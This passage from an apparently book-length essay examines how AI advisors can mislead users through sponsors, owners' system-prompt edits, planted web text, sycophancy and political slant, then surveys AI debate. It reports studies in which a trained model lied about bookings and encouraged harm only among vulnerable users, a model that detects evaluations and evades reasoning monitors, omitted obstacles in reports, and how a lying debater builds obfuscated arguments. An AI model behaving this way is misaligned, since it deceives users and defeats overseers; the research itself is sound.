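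These experiments tested chatbots whose answers served a sponsor. ChatGPT, the largest assistant, doesn't officially work that way. In January 2026, OpenAI set out its rules for ads in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). Ads would be clearly labeled, appear below answers and not influence them. Advertisers would not see conversations. During the first test, no ads would appear near discussions of health, mental health or politics.

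Advertising on ChatGPT has grown quickly since. OpenAI reported in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that by the end of August ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, or roughly $1 per weekly user. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* puts the number of advertisers in late August at 20,000. By October 21, more than 100,000 advertisers had used the ads, which were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

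EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that the system that selects ChatGPT's ads runs separately from the one that writes its replies. However, a language model reads the conversation to nominate suitable ads. If the separation holds, ChatGPT with ads is closest to the neutral chatbot in the book experiments, which barely outsold the search page. The 61 percent figure indicates how much a company could gain by ending the separation.

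Whether it will hold depends largely on OpenAI. *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (Battelle, 2026) notes that the company reserved the right to add new formats and "new ways for businesses to interact with consumers". *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports four changes to the rules between March and August, the last of which allowed some ads in two areas that OpenAI had treated as sensitive. Not every change has favored advertisers. In February, OpenAI described matching ads to past chats as well as the current topic, but *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that by August the company was using only the current topic.

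Google is moving in the same direction. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that in October Google extended ads in AI Mode, its conversational search, to ten more countries and began showing them after follow-up questions in the United States. *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026) describes a listing for a director to build ads for the Gemini app that draw on several messages in a conversation.

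### Instructions from owners and governments

A chatbot's operator normally begins every conversation with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users don't see. One edit to it can change the answers millions of people receive. Schneier and Sanders make a similar point about AI inside government in *Will AI Strengthen or Undermine Democracy?* New leaders find it hard to impose their will on a civil service, but they can easily change the instructions of a model that does its work.

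In February 2025, users discovered that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had been instructed in its system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee, and the company removed the instruction. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI attributed this to an unauthorized change that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

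People noticed the May change because it was so clumsy. An instruction that affected only questions about South Africa might have lasted much longer.

In July, after Grok told a user that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilization, Musk publicly called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it. Soon afterward, an updated Grok named low birth rates instead. The New York Times reported the episode in *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025), for which its reporters put 41 political questions to successive versions of the chatbot. By mid-July, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of them. The edits also had unintended effects. That same month, Grok praised Adolf Hitler in public posts, which xAI blamed on instructions to be blunt and to match the tone of other users.

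Governments can require such instructions by law. Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and when DeepSeek's chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025, it would not discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Governments can also use their buying power, as the United States did in July 2025, when an executive order told federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order doesn't regulate what chatbots tell the public, but a company that sells the same model to agencies and the public may find it simplest to meet the government's requirements for all users.

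These cases show that owners and governments have changed the political answers advisors give, but not how many users changed their minds as a result. Users can see when an advisor refuses to discuss Tiananmen, and curious ones can look elsewhere. Bias would be much harder to notice in an advisor that discussed every subject but described one party's candidates less enthusiastically than other candidates.

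### Text planted by outsiders

Someone who can't edit an advisor's instructions can try to influence its answers by planting text on the web. Developers train language models on web text, and many assistants also search the web before answering, so planted text can reach an answer either way. The user then gets the claim in the advisor's familiar tone, without the strange web address that might have made them doubt it.

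The best-known suspected attempt is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. The sites attract few human readers, so the American Sunlight Project suggested in early 2025 that the material might be intended for AI models instead. That March, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time.

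Alyukov and colleagues, in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* (2025), found a much smaller problem. The four chatbots they tested repeated disinformation in 5 percent of responses and cited Pravda sites in 8 percent. Most of these citations appeared where reliable sources had published little on the question, so the researchers blamed gaps in coverage more than successful manipulation of the models. NewsGuard's figure is much higher partly because the two tests used different questions, and NewsGuard's included leading ones. Both tests are more than a year old, and companies have changed their search tools since.

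If gaps in coverage are the main weakness, national elections are fairly safe, because thousands of articles compete with any planted one. A false story about a candidate for county judge might have no competition. Advisors would then be easiest to mislead in places where the local newspaper has closed, which is also where voters most need them.

### Ways to keep an advisor loyal

A company whose users pay for its advisor has less reason to sell their attention. ChatGPT's more expensive plans carry no ads, and OpenAI lets people on the free plan turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day. But most consumers surveyed for Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* would accept ads in return for free access.

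Commercial steering would therefore fall mainly on people with less money, and ordinary ads show early signs of a similar pattern. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes an audit by Emma Lurie and colleagues, who created 91 simulated ChatGPT accounts and collected 3,602 ads. The odds of seeing an ad fell by 2 percent for every additional $1,000 of household income, which compounds to a drop of about 64 percent over $50,000. This pattern could arise without any intention to target poorer people, and seeing an ad is not the same as getting a slanted answer. But if advertisers could someday pay to influence answers, the same people would probably receive most of the slanted ones.

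Subscriptions don't address political steering. Grok had paying subscribers throughout 2025, but their fees gave them no say over its system prompt. Planted text also reaches both paying and nonpaying users.

Running a model on the user's own device prevents anyone else from rewriting its instructions overnight. But like a local monitor, the model keeps any slant it acquired in training. People who downloaded DeepSeek's model found that it still avoided some subjects that are sensitive in China. However, because the model was open, the company Perplexity was able to retrain it and release a version that answered questions about them. A local model that searches the web can also retrieve planted text.

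Running an open model doesn't guarantee that it will serve the user's interests either. The ten models that so often recommended the expensive flight were all open-weight, and they followed the instructions of whoever wrote the system prompt. A local advisor is therefore only as trustworthy as the app that supplies its instructions, unless users write their own.

Publishing an advisor's instructions would expose the crudest steering. xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts after the incident in May 2025. Disclosure can also help users directly, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found when they showed people a persuasive chatbot's instructions. But training can steer a model without written instructions. In July 2025, users noticed that a new version of Grok sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions about Israel and the Palestinians, although its system prompt did not tell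 it to. Outsiders also need a way to confirm that the published prompt is the one in use.

Independent audits could fill some of these gaps, but they are easy to get wrong. When Maier and colleagues first repeated the flight test, they used a second AI to judge the replies. It counted the word "sponsoring" in the chatbots' hidden reasoning as disclosure to the customer. Chatbots that brought up the sponsored flight therefore seemed to conceal the sponsorship only 3 percent of the time, compared with about 96 percent in the original study, and a regulator who made the same mistake would have declared them honest.

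An audit also has little value if nobody can act on it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop of 30 experts, who stressed that logs and documents support oversight only when a responsible person has the authority and practical ability to intervene.

A duty of loyalty would supply some of that authority. Lawyers and trustees must put their clients' interests ahead of their own, and clients can sue if they don't. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has argued that companies entrusted with personal data should owe their users similar duties, as "information fiduciaries". Under such a duty, a company would break the law if its advisor recommended a flight at twice the price because the airline had paid, and a hidden instruction to do so would be evidence of a breach. OpenAI's promise to keep ads out of answers resembles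 this duty, but OpenAI can revise its promise.

Lina Khan and David Pozen, also legal scholars, objected in 2019 that company directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, whose interests conflict with users' interests whenever the business depends on selling attention. The objection is much weaker for an advisor that users pay for, so a duty of loyalty to users would work better combined with user payment. It may also be unclear who owes the duty. Jenkins and colleagues observe that one AI agent may combine a model, an app, plug-ins and search tools from different companies.

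Loyalty is also harder to define in politics than in travel. A cheaper flight on a similar schedule is better for the traveler, but there is no such standard for a voter choosing between lower taxes and better schools. A court could still forbid an advisor from concealing whose instructions it follows, or from favoring a party in exchange for payment. It could do much less if the advisor's owner sincerely believed its slanted answers were correct.

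Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

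The chatbot that hid its intent to promote certain books might meet every condition except the last, because buying a different $7 novel causes no significant harm. The payday loans are a stronger case, particularly because Article 5 separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities that arise from people's social or economic situation. The law's preamble also does not treat ordinary advertising as harmful manipulation in itself.

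A changed vote might not count as significant harm. An advisor that tricked people out of voting would probably break the law, because losing the chance to vote is a definite loss. If an advisor merely described one candidate less enthusiastically than another, a regulator would have to show that this impaired voters' judgment, changed their decisions and harmed them or somebody else. The best evidence would be the advisor's instructions. If the slant came from training instead, the regulator might need an experiment like the one with the books, and would be unlikely to finish it before election day.

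## Advisors that mislead without being told to

Even if an advisor's owner wants it to be honest, it may have learned in training to agree with its user too readily, favor one side in politics or present guesses as facts. Its user trusts it as much as they would trust a sound advisor.

### How approval teaches flattery

Sycophancy comes partly from how developers train chatbots. A model writes many answers, the developer scores them, and training makes the kinds of answers that score well more likely. Some scores reflect what people liked. People like both correct answers and agreement, so when the two conflict, a score based on approval may favor the agreeable answer.

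On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main score, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In some cases, the chatbot's memory of its user also made the flattery worse, though OpenAI had no evidence of a general effect. Such an effect would matter for personal advisors designed to remember years of conversations.

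The update had done well on standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Measuring user satisfaction couldn't have revealed the problem, because users liked the sycophantic version. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to treat it as a reason to block a release.

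*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of training a chatbot in public use, reports that people often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so the ratings reward flattery. The developers did not train the model directly on these ratings and used them only as an additional score when ranking candidate answers.

### Learning whom to manipulate

Training on approval can also teach a model to manipulate. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users. Before this training, the model behaved well in nearly all situations. Afterward, when a booking tool failed, it lied that it had booked the ticket or tried to talk the user out of the trip. When users asked about politics, it inferred their opinions from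 their questions and strongly agreed, however extreme they were.

In another test, the model acted as a therapist. The researchers made as few as 2 percent of the simulated users gullible or overdependent. These users gave good ratings when the model encouraged harmful wishes, such as taking drugs, while the rest gave good ratings to sound advice. The model learned to use background information to tell the two groups apart, and it encouraged harmful behavior only among the vulnerable users. If 2 percent of users were vulnerable, an auditor who read conversations with 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36 percent chance of seeing none from that group (0.98⁵⁰).

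The remedies Williams and colleagues tried were only partly effective. Mixing safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harmful behavior but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using another AI to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but the model sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead.

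The experiment is good evidence that ratings alone can teach a model targeted manipulation. But the users were simulated, their descriptions made the gullible ones fairly easy to spot, and the model is now old, so the experiment gives little idea of how common this is in commercial products. A personal advisor could infer how suggestible its user is from much more than a short description.

### What flattery does to people's judgment

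*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 11 leading models, AI affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did, even when users described deception or illegal acts. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it.

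Flattery can also harden political opinions. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Steve Rathje and colleagues had 3,285 people talk with chatbots in three experiments. According to Hedrih's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (2026), some chatbots had instructions to affirm a person's view on an issue such as gun control, others to question it, and a control group chatted about cats and dogs. The flattering chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while the challenging ones made them less extreme and less certain. Yet people considered the flattering chatbots unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased, so someone who chose an advisor for its apparent fairness might well choose a flattering one.

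The third experiment separated one-sided facts from validation. The facts were mainly responsible for changing opinions, while people enjoyed the validation. A developer could therefore make the advisor feel less sycophantic by removing the compliments, and most of its effect on opinions would remain. As with the sponsored books, a fact-checker might find little to flag. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) distinguishes sycophancy, which reinforces what a person already believes, from hallucination, which introduces falsehoods.

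These results come from chatbots that researchers had told to flatter. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) note in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that standard models had no effect on political attitudes in the same research. Their own experiment suggests that ordinary sycophancy does less harm than most experts expect. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each, drawn from 30 tasks such as investing, sharing money and supporting public policies. People first indicated which way they leaned, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot.

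The chatbot gave 63 percent more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without a chatbot. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82 percent had predicted the chatbot would push people further apart. Instructing it to be more sycophantic weakened this convergence but did not leave people further apart than having no chatbot.

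Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect flattery and discount it. Suppose an honest advisor agrees with its user 90 percent of the time when the user is right and 20 percent of the time when the user is wrong. Its agreement multiplies the odds that the user is right by 4.5, which raises a 50 percent chance to 82 percent. If a sycophantic advisor agrees 95 percent of the time when the user is right and 80 percent when the user is wrong, its agreement should raise the chance to only 54 percent. A user who knows how much the advisor flatters can make that adjustment, but one who takes it for an honest advisor will be 28 points too confident.

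Repeated agreement might make the error larger. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a mathematical model in which a user shares a hunch, a sycophantic AI affirms it, and the user returns with a bolder version, which the AI also affirms. In this model, even a perfectly rational user can become confident in something false. Conlon and Schwardmann measured decisions right after a conversation, so they can't rule out such a spiral over months. But they found that people who used AI at least weekly converged more than others, which is mildly reassuring.

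Weeks of flattery may also change how people feel about one another. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports the effect in its title after comparing sycophantic AI with a neutral AI that did not take the user's side. People who lose patience with friends who disagree will have fewer chances to find out that their advisor is wrong.

### Political slant absorbed in training

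Models can absorb a political slant from the text they learn from and from the people who rate their answers. Most tests place leading models left of center. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to 100 (most liberal). Seven averaged between 19 and 39, while Grok averaged about −8, which was not clearly different from zero. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) also found that larger models tended toward the libertarian left, but does not treat this as proof that every model has a stable ideology.

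AI models' answers to political questions depend heavily on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) put survey questions to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table covers the 500 questions that most divided Democrats from Republicans.

| How the asker was introduced | Answers closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' |
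|---|---|
| No introduction | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The researchers also asked the models which answer the questioner wanted to hear. When the questioner gave no introduction, the models picked the Democratic answer 75 percent of the time and usually guessed that the questioner was a researcher or pollster. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that part of the measured slant is sycophancy toward an imagined auditor. An advisor with information about its user's politics might therefore pull conservatives and progressives in opposite directions while seeming fair to both.

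Slant also varies with the task, so an advisor that leans left when answering a questionnaire could lean right when summarizing news. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) gave models equal shares of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news articles to summarize. One version of Gemma 3 wrote summaries with 66 percent right-leaning content, while some small versions of Qwen2.5 reached 44 to 54 percent left-leaning content. Centrist views made up between 4 and 22 percent of the content, instead of a third.

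The evidence on whether such slant moves voters is mixed. For *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Potter and colleagues had 935 registered American voters discuss the presidential candidates with chatbots that had no instructions to persuade. The Democratic candidate's lead among these voters grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. But the standard chatbots that Rathje and colleagues tested did not shift opinions on gun control and other polarizing issues. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), by Luettgau and colleagues, suggests that voters can learn roughly as much from chatbots as from searching the internet themselves.

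### Chatbots as voting advisors

As many as 13 percent of eligible voters used conversational AI during the 2024 UK general election, according to research cited by Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) in *Polistemics*. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash on a basic part of voting advice, telling someone where a party stands. For the 2025 German and Dutch elections, they gave each model a passage based on a party's own explanation of its position. They then removed the passage, made it vague or added one that contradicted it. Three smaller AI models judged whether the answers were faithful to the evidence, impartial and suitably certain.

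The models averaged 97 percent for Germany when the evidence was clear, 86 percent when it was missing, 85 percent when it was vague and 80 percent when it was contradictory. GPT-5.4 always declined to answer when it had no evidence, but when passages contradicted each other, it often accepted whichever came first. Claude and Qwen usually acknowledged that the evidence was missing, but sometimes answered from memory anyway. Claude's answers from memory matched the party's real position 93 percent of the time, and Qwen's did 79 percent of the time. Such answers will become less accurate when parties change their positions after a model's training ends.

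The models also softened the parties' language. GPT-5.4 did this most, and the far-right AfD was the party most affected. Hiding the parties' names reduced the softening. Voters who read only such summaries might think the parties were more alike than they are. The evidence of softening is less certain than the other findings, because the AI judges disagreed more about it than about other signs of partiality, and no humans checked their scores.

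Tools that have to find their own evidence seem to do worse. Peters and colleagues cite tests in which such tools' answers deviated from parties' official positions 25 to 54 percent of the time.

Before the Dutch election in October 2025, the country's data protection authority gave four chatbots the views of fictional voters and asked which party best suited each voter. In 56 percent of cases, the chatbots named either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA, although the voters' views matched a much wider range of parties. A test for left-right bias might miss this error, because the chatbots favored one party on each side over those in between.

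### Guesses presented as facts

Voters can allow for gaps in an advisor's knowledge only if it discloses them. AA-Omniscience, a test by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model that fails to answer a question correctly gives a wrong answer instead of declining. The figures below come from the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

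| Model | Guessed when it could not answer correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

Suppose a voter asks 100 questions about local candidates and the advisor can't answer 30 of them correctly. If it guesses on 59 percent of those 30 instead of declining to answer, the voter gets about 18 wrong answers, compared with about one if it guesses on 4 percent. A model with a higher rate may still make fewer errors overall if it knows more, because it has fewer occasions to guess. The comparison is also imperfect because the firm ran the models at different effort settings. Still, such a wide range among leading models suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce guessing.

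### How readily people follow advice

A flawed advisor does more harm if people do what it recommends. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a nationally representative trial of 6,474 people in which up to 79 percent followed a chatbot's advice on health, careers or relationships after a single 20-minute conversation. More than 60 percent did so even when the stakes were high. In their own trial with the barking dog, people followed 77 percent of the recommendations that came with flattery, more than for any other tactic. They flagged only 4 percent of the flattering messages as manipulative. These figures measure a chatbot's influence rather than harm, since following good advice is sensible.

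The best evidence on harm in ordinary use comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. About one in 1,300 (0.076 percent) carried a severe risk that Claude would distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. The usual cause was flattering agreement, and outright fabrication was rare. About 5 percent of conversations about society and culture carried a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, moral judgments or actions.

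These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of distorting reality. Sharma and colleagues examined conversations one at a time, so they couldn't measure how small distortions accumulate. They also mostly classified the potential for harm, since they could seldom tell from a transcript what someone went on to believe or do.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received more thumbs-up than average. So did those in which users had visibly adopted a false belief, which suggests that the users hadn't noticed. This seems to conflict with Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that people considered a more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. Perhaps people dislike extra flattery when they are dividing up an investment but welcome it when they are emotionally attached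 to a belief. If so, user approval could be an especially unreliable guide to the quality of political advice.

### Training and testing for even-handedness

Developers can reduce political slant if they measure it well. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers to matching requests about subjects on opposite sides of politics, such as socialism and capitalism, to find bias that is hard for a user to see in any single answer. In one pair, GPT-5.5 wrote a strong critique of Christianity but refused to attack Islam in the same way, and instead offered narrower criticism of certain laws and movements.

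The researchers scored paired answers for balance of tone and for helpfulness. A model that hedges everything can score well on balance and still be useless, and a helpful model can be slanted if it argues whatever it is asked to argue. To prevent hedging, their training method multiplies the balance score by a helpfulness score, so an evasive answer gets a low reward even if it is neutral. On a separate set of training requests, the method rewards only helpfulness.

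Training Qwen3-14B, a small model, on about 500 requests of each kind raised its score from 20.9 to 61.5 percent on balance and from 51.6 to 95.1 percent on helpfulness. It then outscored every leading model in the comparison, including GPT-5.5, which scored 38.0 and 76.3 percent. It also improved on tests that differed from the training, so the slant in larger models is probably not an unavoidable result of learning from human writing. Newer models don't always score higher, though. Grok 4.3 averaged 48.4 percent across the two measures, well below the 67.5 percent of the earlier Grok 4.1 Fast.

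A test that rewards equal tone could also penalize an advisor for being accurate, since an accurate advisor should criticize one campaign more if it makes more false claims than its opponent. Phan and colleagues also relied on AI judges, which may share some of the slant they were supposed to detect. A better audit would check facts separately. It would also send the same requests from users with different political histories, because the models Törnberg and Schimmel tested adapted so much to the asker.

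### An advisor with aims of its own

A misaligned advisor, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, could mislead its user to further those aims, whereas sycophancy, slant and guessing don't require an AI to have any purpose of its own. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an online essay, describes a hypothetical AI that tries to convince a politician that a longtime adviser is disloyal. The politician has learned to listen to the AI because it has so often been right. It points out everything that counts against the adviser, and when the politician asks for evidence on the other side, it supplies the weakest available.

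The AI in the story also fabricates some evidence, but the essay suggests that carefully selected true facts would often be enough. It argues that trusting such an AI would usually be in the politician's interest, since rivals who trusted their own AIs would work faster. This differs from the usual picture of manipulation, in which a wary person resists a salesman. Even so, the essay predicts that the AI would succeed with claims that are surprising but no stranger than other things it has correctly told people, rather than with absurd ones.

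The essay deliberately assumes that developers have taken no precautions, and it has no experiments to support its argument. The closest evidence is the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, in which a hidden persuader had little effect but had only a few weeks to earn its users' trust.

Developers test models for misaligned behavior before release. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Added instructions in OpenAI's coding agent substantially reduced these omissions. If a political advisor similarly failed to mention that it couldn't open one candidate's program, the user would get a lopsided comparison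 that looked complete.

Tests of this kind can rule out frequent misconduct more easily than rare misconduct. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent tests, its true rate of misconduct could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a model answering ten million political questions would give about 30,000 misleading answers.

Even this calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. OpenAI's safety report, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Both findings make good test results weaker evidence that the model has no hidden aims, though neither shows that it has any.

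Researchers can also look for hidden aims in a model's internal activity. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports that translating this activity into text is proving workable, and that such tools are forming the basis of monitors Anthropic already runs on deployed models. Lindsey's team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary defense. Lindsey also writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. An advisor that has learned to be candid about medicine or code may therefore be less candid about an election, so developers would have to test its political advice separately.

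## Whether AI debate could keep an advisor truthful

A user who suspects an advisor of bias or guesswork can rarely prove it, because the advisor knows far more about the subject. AI debate is meant to offset this disadvantage by adding a second AI that knows as much as the first. The two argue for opposite answers before a less capable judge, and only the winner is rewarded. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method as a way to train AI systems that are more capable than the people supervising them.

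### A debate about a tax and rents

Suppose a city wants to charge landlords $50 a month for every flat they rent out. A voter asks whether the charge would raise current tenants' rents by more than $20 a month over the next year. One AI answers yes and another answers no.

1. The Yes AI argues that landlords will pass most of the $50 on to their tenants.
2. The No AI attacks that step. The city's rent law limits increases for current tenants to 2 percent a year, which is $18 on a typical rent of $900.
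3. The Yes AI replies that the law lets landlords add new taxes on top of the limit.
4. The No AI answers that this exception covers only taxes on land, and the new charge is on flats.
5. The voter reads the one sentence of the law that contains the exception and decides which AI has described it correctly.

The voter doesn't need to understand how rental markets work. The debate also leaves out a lot, such as whether landlords might sell their flats or neglect repairs. Irving and colleagues intend these omissions. Each AI has to choose its strongest line of argument, and it loses if it switches to another. If the Yes AI had had a better reply at any step, it would have used it, so one line argued by two strong opponents is evidence about all the lines they didn't pursue. Similarly, a novice at the board game Go can't tell whether a master's opening move was good, but can count the score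 after two masters have played the game out.

The method relies on the hypothesis that, in a debate, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues tested this on a very small scale. Two programs, one of them lying, argued about which handwritten digit an image showed. They took turns revealing six pixels to an image classifier, which saw nothing else of the image. The classifier was right 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were chosen at random and 88.9 percent of the time after a debate. In those debates, the lying program had to name its false answer in advance. When it could change its answer during the debate, accuracy was only 74.4 percent. A debate for voters should therefore make each AI commit to an answer at the start.

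Developers could use debate to train an advisor by having it argue against a copy of itself and rewarding whichever copy convinces the judge. The advisor would then answer users without showing them a debate. Alternatively, users could watch debates live and judge for themselves. Irving and colleagues intended debate for training, but most experiments have tested live debates.

### What the theory proves

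The best-known argument for debate comes from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. In this argument, the judge is a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's size, such as the square or cube.

If one AI argues unopposed, such a judge can settle questions in the class NP, where a correct "yes" has a proof that is quick to check, however hard it was to find. For example, anyone can check a finished sudoku grid, even if the puzzle was very large and took a long time to solve.

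If two AIs debate perfectly, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of moves. A proof might have to cover every possible reply, so it could be far too long to read. PSPACE contains all of NP, and researchers believe it is much larger.

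Let H be the judge, q the question and x an argument. A single AI can establish statements of the form ∃x H(q, x), meaning there is an argument the judge accepts. Adding an opponent gives ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning there is an argument the judge accepts whatever reply y the opponent makes. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every", and a polynomial number of turns reaches PSPACE.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers, and the same procedure would work for a voter roll. Suppose an AI claims that a roll of one million names includes 212 people who have died. It must also give the count for each half of the roll. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong, and the opposing AI picks a wrong half. After about 20 steps, the AIs are arguing about one name, which the judge can look up. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) strengthens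 the result by showing that, in theory, the number of points a judge has to inspect need only grow with the logarithm of the problem's size, so doubling the problem adds only a small, fixed amount of work.

These proofs assume debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who always decides the last small point correctly. Irving and colleagues call the comparison with complexity theory an analogy, and worry that people judge arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion. A debate follows only one line of argument, so its outcome may also depend on a premise that both AIs accept but the judge rejects. For example, a voter who is sure that landlords ignore the rent law may side with the Yes AI whatever the law contains.

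### Cases too large to check

Real AIs have limited computing power, which gives a dishonest debater a way to win. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes tests in which people debated physics questions before human judges. The dishonest side could often build an obfuscated argument, a false case so large that neither side can find the flaw, even though both know there is one.

Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a code-breaking challenge. Quick tests show that it is the product of smaller numbers, but nobody has found them. A liar who claims that RSA-2048 has no factors can pick a number X and argue that there are none below X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to factor RSA-2048 to know which.

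Something similar could happen in the debate about rents. Suppose the Yes AI presents a forecast built on 1,000 assumptions. The No AI can cite similar taxes that had no such effect elsewhere, but it can't identify the wrong assumption. If only one is wrong and the judge checks 20 at random, there is a 98 percent chance that all 20 will hold up. They would also hold up in an honest forecast, so the judge can hardly tell the two forecasts apart.

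Barnes and Christiano describe how to construct such arguments. The liar picks a smaller claim that would probably be true if the liar's answer were right, and would have about an even chance of being true if the answer were wrong. The liar defends that claim, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats the process. Honest experts, by contrast, may have long experience that justifies their confidence in a conclusion but be unable to set out an argument in which a layperson could check every step.

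The problem undermines much of the original theory. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters can do only polynomial work, a judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who can toss coins. In theory, a debate between realistic AIs might therefore settle few questions beyond those a single AI could settle by presenting a proof.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

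One solution is to have the debaters write out a complete argument that people could check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves that an honest debater can then win with limited computing power. But this gives up the main attraction of debate, which is that nobody has to write or read the whole argument.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the debate short by giving the two AIs different jobs. The prover splits its claim into a few smaller ones. The estimator gives the probability that each is true, but doesn't have to find a false one. The prover then picks one and bets that the estimate is too high or too low. The AIs repeat this with smaller and smaller claims until they reach one that a person can judge. The prover earns points for betting in the right direction, and more if the estimate was further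 off.

Under these rules, a prover gains almost nothing from obfuscation if it can't locate the flaw in its own argument. Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither AI knows which. The estimator gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points, and after another split of the same kind it is off by about 1 point.

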